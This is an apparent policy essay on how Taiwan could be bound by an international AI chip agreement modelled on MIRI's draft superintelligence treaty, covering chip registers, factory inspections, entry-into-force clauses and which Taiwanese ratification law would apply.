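The government's 2026 budget shows how slow this legislature can be. Legislators passed it on the night of 14 August 2026, after about a year of deliberation. No budget in the ROC's history had passed so late, according to フォーカス台湾's *台湾、今年度予算成立 約15兆円 中華民国史上最も遅く* (2026). Legislators cut about NT$48 billion, or less than 2 percent, from the cabinet's plan, leaving roughly NT$3 trillion.

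Taiwan's Budget Act requires the legislature to pass the budget a month before the financial year begins. The deadline for the 2026 budget was the end of November 2025, and legislators missed it by more than eight months. International agreements have no such deadline. They also have no equivalent of the rule that lets ministries keep spending on existing programmes while they wait for a budget.

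If the cabinet submitted the ART in February 2027 and the review took as long as the budget's, the vote would come in early 2028. The present legislature's term ends in January 2028, so newly elected members could end up deciding. This estimate is pessimistic because a delay to the agreement could cost exporters in every party's districts, whereas a late budget mainly embarrasses the cabinet. The United States can also add to the pressure at any time.

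The two agreements had very different histories:

| | 2023 agreement | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 1 June 2023 | 12 February 2026 |
| Majority in the legislature | DPP | KMT and Taiwan People's Party |
| Taiwan's tariff cuts | None | Most tariffs on American goods |
| American legal basis | Act of Congress | Presidential tariff powers, which the Supreme Court rejected |
| Vote in Taipei | July 2023 | None by early December 2026 |
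| Entry into force | 10 December 2024 | Not in force |

The ART has not yet reached the opposition, so the difference cannot yet be attributed to the change of majority. The 2023 vote shows that both main parties will quickly approve an agreement with the United States that does not harm their voters. They might not do so if the agreement did real harm, even though the United States sells Taiwan its weapons. The fight over the defence budget suggests that legislators do not simply defer to the cabinet on security.

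The ART first stalled because of a problem in American law. The White House had relied on a disputed presidential power, and Taiwan could not sensibly ratify the agreement while the American side of it was not in place. An AI agreement could have the same problem if the United States promised something that only Congress could deliver, such as a permanent limit on American AI companies. Congress passed a law approving the 2023 agreement about two months after it was signed, a modest delay that gave the agreement a much firmer legal basis.

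Taiwan's negotiators would also have to decide whether to put chip obligations in a broad trade deal. The ART covers export controls on AI chips along with imported cars and ractopamine, a feed additive used in pigs, so legislators who support the controls may still vote against the whole agreement. A separate agreement would let them consider inspections at TSMC without also having to settle the dispute over pork. But it would not include the lower tariffs, which may be an opposition legislator's best reason to vote for any of the obligations.

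## How an AI agreement could bind TSMC

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement on AI chips in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to postpone it, possibly for decades, because they think it could kill everyone. No government has adopted the draft, but its fifteen articles are specific enough to test against Taiwan's position.

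### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. By 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than ten times the upper limit, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide from May 2026. The agreement would therefore stop leading AI companies from training new models the way they do now.

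To enforce these limits, members would keep track of the chips:

- **Existing chips.** Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each member would register these groups within 120 days, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register every 90 days.
- **New chips.** Monitoring would begin at the factory and continue through packaging and sale until someone installed the chips in a declared facility. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
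- **Total output.** The agreement's governing council could cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

That council, the Executive Council, would at first consist of the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body.

Non-members would have few rights. Only members could own AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Article XII would let a member, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities anywhere if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence.

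The draft is open only to states, so Taiwan could not join in the ordinary way. Read literally, it would leave no lawful place for the factories that make most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem in their notes and suggest either an arrangement like Taiwan's nuclear inspections or a declaration that Taiwan considers itself bound and will admit inspectors. The 2026 summary does not mention Taiwan.

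The ROC signed and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty before losing its UN seat, so the notes are wrong to describe Taiwan as following it "without having signed it". Taiwan would have no such ratification to rely on under a new AI agreement.

Other proposals have concentrated on the technical side. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. The paper does not count MIRI's draft among the three, perhaps because the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex. The comparison deliberately leaves out disputes over sovereignty.

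### A register and a right of entry

Suppose an agreement required Taiwan to make TSMC enter every advanced AI chip in an international register before the chip left the factory. TSMC would also have to admit inspectors to check the entries.

Inspectors would look for undeclared production and confirm the factory's declared capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists cameras, employee interviews and stock audits among the inspectors' tools. Companies would also document every transfer and storage of chips along the supply chain.

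A register without inspectors would be easy to cheat. For example, TSMC might process 10,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, for one customer. If each wafer had room for 60 AI chips and 70 percent of them worked, 420,000 chips should enter the register. Reporting that only 67 percent worked would leave out 18,000 good chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The missing chips would reach that total in about 16 hours if they were as fast as H100s and ran together as efficiently.

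Memory makers could provide a check from outside Taiwan. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If each chip in the example took six stacks, the customer would need 2.52 million stacks for 420,000 chips. A register listing only 402,000 chips would leave 108,000 stacks unexplained. Some might have broken during packaging, so inspectors would still want to see TSMC's scrap.

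The register would not show where to find chips that TSMC had already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Inspectors and intelligence agencies elsewhere would have to find the rest.

### Taiwanese law or a three-way agreement

Taiwan could accept both demands by itself. The Legislative Yuan would pass a law requiring TSMC to register its chips and admit inspectors, and the government would publicly declare itself bound by the agreement. The law could set penalties and specify what inspectors were allowed to copy, so TSMC would know what it had to do.

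Other governments could do little to hold Taiwan to the law, however, because its legislature could later weaken it, as it arguably did with the human rights covenants. The law could name the Coalition Technical Body's staff as inspectors but could not require them to come, since the United States and China would decide what that body did.

Under the nuclear model, the United States and an inspectorate both help hold Taiwan to its promise. IAEA inspections have continued for more than fifty years, although Taiwan left the agency in 1971. In a similar agreement on chips, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) would agree on Taiwan's obligations, and both would sign a second agreement with the inspectorate on how to check compliance. If Taiwan broke its promise, the United States could stop the sale of chipmaking machines. If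 the inspectorate withdrew, American inspectors could take over.

The PRC was not in the IAEA when the agency's nuclear arrangement with Taiwan began, but it would be a founding member with a veto in an AI inspectorate modeled on MIRI's proposal.

China might choose not to use its veto, because without inspections in Taiwan, most of the world's AI chips would leave the factory uncounted, many of them for American companies. The draft would also let Beijing consent quietly, by not vetoing a decision made by others. The Executive Council can delegate powers to the Coalition Technical Body, whose decisions stand unless the United States or China vetoes them. The body's director-general could then sign with AIT and TECRO.

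TSMC would worry about inspectors learning who its customers are and what share of its chips work, because that information would be valuable to Chinese competitors. Taiwan should therefore be able to refuse particular inspectors, and the inspectorate should report only totals and discrepancies to governments.

Inspectors would have to go inside chip factories. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile factories and could weigh or X-ray departing vehicles. This worked because missiles are large. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much harder to tell from the outside what a chip can do.

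### A chip-producing entity

Taiwan could instead join an AI agreement in its own right as a "chip-producing entity," just as the Pacific tuna commission admits it as a "fishing entity" with a vote. Inspectors would deal directly with Taipei, and any member could complain if TSMC broke the rules. China would have to accept this arrangement during negotiations, but it could not easily remove Taiwan afterwards.

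MIRI's draft would need large changes first. Ordinary members can recommend amendments, but only the Executive Council can adopt them, so Taiwan would have little say even if it were admitted as an entity.

A member that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice, and during that time it must disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment or hand them over. Taiwan would lose its most important industry, while most countries would lose some data centres. Taiwan's legislators could reasonably object to joining an agreement that would be ruinous to leave and that gave Taiwan no vote on the rules.

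A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give Taiwan a better starting point. Its fifteen-member council would decide most questions by majority vote, and China would have a permanent seat but no veto. Each party would also have one vote in a conference of all parties, which an entity such as Taiwan could join if the treaty allowed it.

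### Trade bans and American export rules

Members could also refuse to trade with Taiwan until it complied. An American ban on wildlife products from Taiwan helped push it to tighten its wildlife law in 1994. TSMC would be far more exposed to trade restrictions than the sellers of those products were, because it cannot make its most advanced chips without foreign machines.

But most American AI companies depend on TSMC, whereas the United States could do without Taiwanese handbags. A ban that closed TSMC's factories would also stop the supply of chips for phones and other ordinary products. Scher and colleagues might accept some of this disruption, since their draft agreement would halt AI chip production that inspectors cannot monitor. Taiwan would know that governments would find it harder to accept.

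Whether the ban covered Taiwan would also depend on its wording. Britain and the United States decided that the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-party states did not cover Taiwan, which they did not recognise as a state. MIRI's draft covers sales to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State", so it would cover sales to TSMC whether or not Taiwan is considered a state.

TSMC would be inside a country that is party to the agreement only if Taiwan were treated as part of China, as Beijing claims it is. TSMC's sales to a company in Shenzhen would then count as transfers within China, which are normally approved under the draft agreement. The United States has spent years trying to prevent such sales, so it would need different wording.

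Article XII is more dangerous. It forbids members to use force as a pretext for acquiring territory, but Beijing says Taiwan is already its territory. Suppose China attacked a factory in Hsinchu and claimed to have evidence of a superintelligence project there. The Executive Council would review the attack, but it acts by consensus, so China could probably block a finding against itself. No government in Taipei could safely accept the draft without an exception for factories open to inspectors.

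American export rules already apply to TSMC without a vote in Taiwan, and Washington could make registration a condition of its licences. It would have much more trouble getting inspectors into a factory in Taiwan. The existing rules also did not keep TSMC's chips out of Huawei's processors, and China, the rules' main target, would not rely on them.

### China's ratification and the World Health Organization

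Beijing would probably prefer to claim that its own ratification covered Taiwan and then settle the details with the inspectorate. Beijing made a similar arrangement with the World Health Organization in 2005.

Governments were then revising the International Health Regulations, the WHO's main legal rules for controlling the international spread of disease. In May 2005 China's health minister announced that the ministry had signed a memorandum with the WHO on technical exchanges with Taiwanese experts, according to *Taiwan Membership Rejected by World Health Organisation*, a news report republished by UNPO, an association of unrepresented peoples. Observers saw the memorandum as an attempt to prevent a direct link between the WHO and a contact point in Taiwan, according to *The limits of global health diplomacy* (Herington and Lee, 2014).

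Neither the WHO nor China has published the text of their 2005 memorandum. The Taipei Times reported that a KMT spokesman, who had obtained the contents from Beijing, said the WHO could invite Taiwanese experts to technical activities as individuals. *The limits of global health diplomacy* adds that Taiwanese officials could attend only in a personal capacity and with approval from China's health ministry, and that the WHO agreed not to invite anyone of director-general rank or above. Before 2005, Taiwanese specialists had occasionally been able to advise the WHO. Under the memorandum, the paper reports, they attended only 21 of about a thousand meetings.

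Taiwan's access improved after Ma Ying-jeou became president in 2008 and relations with Beijing warmed. In January 2009 the WHO invited Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control to be a contact point under the health regulations. It addressed the invitation to the agency's director "in Taipei", which avoided naming a country, according to the Taipei Times (2011).

However, the WHO had not changed its view of Taiwan's status. Chao (2011), in *Memo says Taiwan not a party to IHR*, reported that a leaked internal document said Taiwan, "as a province of China, cannot be party" to the regulations. A few days later, the Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's foreign ministry had confirmed that the 2005 memorandum existed and that the WHO and China had put it into effect.

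The World Medical Association says Taiwan had "very limited access" to technical briefings even when it was an observer at the WHO's annual assembly. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026), Beijing said Taiwan had no right to attend the assembly without its approval. It also said that it had approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO technical activities in the past year and that Taiwan could freely exchange information on health emergencies.

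An AI inspectorate could sign a similar memorandum with Beijing, but Beijing would have much less to bargain with because it could not let inspectors into a factory in Hsinchu. Taiwan's government would be very unlikely to admit inspectors who came with Beijing's permission instead of its own. In the WHO's case, Taiwan wanted to attend meetings, and the WHO could keep it out.

Beijing's claim to Taiwan could put China in breach of the agreement. MIRI's draft requires each member to register the larger groups of AI chips "within their jurisdiction" within 120 days. If China insisted that its jurisdiction included Taiwan, it would have to register chips on an island it does not control.

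### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who consents | Legislative Yuan vote | Who inspects | If Taiwan breaks the rules | How easily undone | Beijing's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese law and a declaration | Taiwan | Yes | Taiwanese officials or invited foreigners | Taiwanese courts can penalise TSMC, but other governments have no treaty to invoke | Legislators can repeal the law by simple majority | Taiwan is acting like a state |
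| Three-way agreement | Taiwan, the United States and the inspectorate | Yes, unless a statute authorises it first | The inspectorate, with Americans in reserve | Washington can stop supplies | Any of the three can give notice | Washington and the inspectorate are treating Taipei as a government |
| Entity clause | Taiwan and the negotiating states, including China | Yes | The inspectorate | Members can use the agreement's own penalties | Members must amend the text, or Taiwan must leave | A separate seat implies statehood |
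| Trade bans on non-parties | The states imposing the ban | Only if Taiwan changes its law in response | Nobody, unless Taiwan agrees | TSMC loses machines and customers | Each government can relax its ban | Taiwan is part of China, so it is not a non-party |
| American export rules alone | The United States | No | American officials, without a right to enter factories in Taiwan | Washington can fine TSMC or cut off its suppliers | Washington can change the rules alone | The rules target China |
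| China's ratification | China and the inspectorate | No | Nobody in practice | China is answerable for factories it cannot control | Beijing can withhold its cooperation | None, since this is its own position |

The three-way agreement best fits a register with inspections. It gives inspectors a right of entry that Taiwan has accepted, and gives a government with real leverage over TSMC a role in enforcement. Taiwan would probably still need a law to spell out TSMC's duties. An entity clause would be fairer, because Taiwan could vote on the rules, but China would have to agree to it openly, whereas the three-way agreement would only require China not to veto it.

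### When the agreement would take effect

Several deadlines in MIRI's draft run from the day the agreement enters into force, but none of the fifteen articles specifies when that is. Negotiators might want the agreement to take effect only once its members have most of the world's chipmaking capacity, so that nobody has to accept limits while a large producer stays outside. Because Taiwan is excluded from treaties, that condition could prevent the agreement from ever taking effect.

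Suppose Taiwan has 90 percent of the world's capacity to make advanced AI chips. The agreement takes effect when its parties have 80 percent. Taiwan could not become a party, so even if every eligible state ratified, the parties would have only 10 percent. Taiwan's share would have to fall to 20 percent before they could meet the condition.

Negotiators could try to fix this in three ways:

- **Leave Taiwan out of the total.** The United States, China and South Korea would then have 9 of the remaining 10 points, or 90 percent. The agreement would take effect while covering only 9 percent of actual capacity.
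- **Count Taiwan as part of China.** China would have 93 percent and could bring the agreement into force by itself, before an inspector had seen a single TSMC factory in Taiwan.
- **Count arrangements with non-parties.** If the same three states ratified and Taiwan accepted inspections through a three-way agreement, the total would be 99 percent.

Only the last of these makes the figure match what inspectors can see. A clause could achieve this by counting factories instead of states:

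> 1. This Agreement enters into force thirty days after the preparatory inspectorate certifies that covered factories have at least 80 percent of the world's capacity to make AI chips.
> 2. A factory is covered once the authority that enforces the law at its site has agreed in writing to apply Article VI there, and inspectors have completed a first visit. That authority need not be a Party.
> 3. Parties shall treat a covered factory as if it were in a Party's territory for the purposes of trade and ownership under Articles I and VI. They shall not use force against it under Article XII.
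> 4. A factory stops being covered if inspectors have no access to it for sixty days, but the Agreement remains in force.
> 5. Nothing done under this Article affects any position on the status of a territory or authority.

The second paragraph avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a state. Beijing could claim to be the authority in Hsinchu, but it could not arrange the inspectors' visit. The third lets TSMC keep buying machines and selling chips, which gives Taiwan a good reason to accept inspections. If Taiwan shuts the inspectors out, the fourth keeps the agreement in force, but TSMC loses its protection. The signatories would have to set up a temporary inspectorate, since the permanent one would not exist before the agreement took effect.

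This clause would let Taiwan's legislature hold up the whole agreement, because the other states could never get past 10 percent without Taiwan. A delay could be long, since this legislature passed its last budget more than eight months late. Taiwan could also use its position to demand a vote on the rules or better protection from attack.

Negotiators could reduce that power by bringing the agreement into force in two steps. The limits on training would take effect once the United States and China had both ratified, and the 80 percent condition would apply only to the rules on chip production. Inspectors could start with data centres in those two countries. Until they could also count new chips, they would be less confident that nobody was building a secret data centre.

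### Which Taiwanese law would apply

If China were also a party to the agreement, Taiwan's politicians would probably argue over which law governed their approval of it. The Conclusion of Treaties Act requires only a simple majority, but it does not cover agreements with mainland China.

The argument for using the treaty act is that Taiwan would be dealing with the United States and an international inspectorate. China would also be a member, as it is in the WTO and the Pacific tuna commission, but belonging to the same organisation as China is different from signing an agreement with it.

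Opponents could answer that Taiwan was in effect making a deal with Beijing, because under MIRI's draft China would hold one of the two seats on the Executive Council and could block any change to TSMC's obligations. On that reading, the act on relations with the mainland would apply. If the agreement also had major political effects, so would the 2019 rules, which require three-quarters votes in the legislature and a national referendum that is almost impossible to win.

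The case for applying the treaty act is strong if Taiwan signs only with Washington and the inspectorate. It is weaker if Taiwan joins the main agreement beside China, and would then depend partly on the council's design. With fifteen council members and a conference of all parties, the body would look like an international organisation. If the council had only two members and one was China, joining would look much more like negotiating with Beijing.

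Taiwan would have to settle early whether the treaty act or the 2019 rules govern the agreement, because the 2019 rules apply even before talks begin and void any agreement that breaks them. If the government relied on the treaty act and a court later ruled that the 2019 rules applied, Taiwan's commitment could become void after inspectors had started work.

Before talks began, the legislature could pass a short statute placing agreements on AI chips under the Conclusion of Treaties Act, even if China was also a party. A simple majority would normally be enough to override the older rules. Opponents could fairly complain that the statute had set aside a safeguard meant to be much harder to pass. The government could answer them better if the statute covered only chip registration and inspections and left every other agreement with Beijing under the existing rules.
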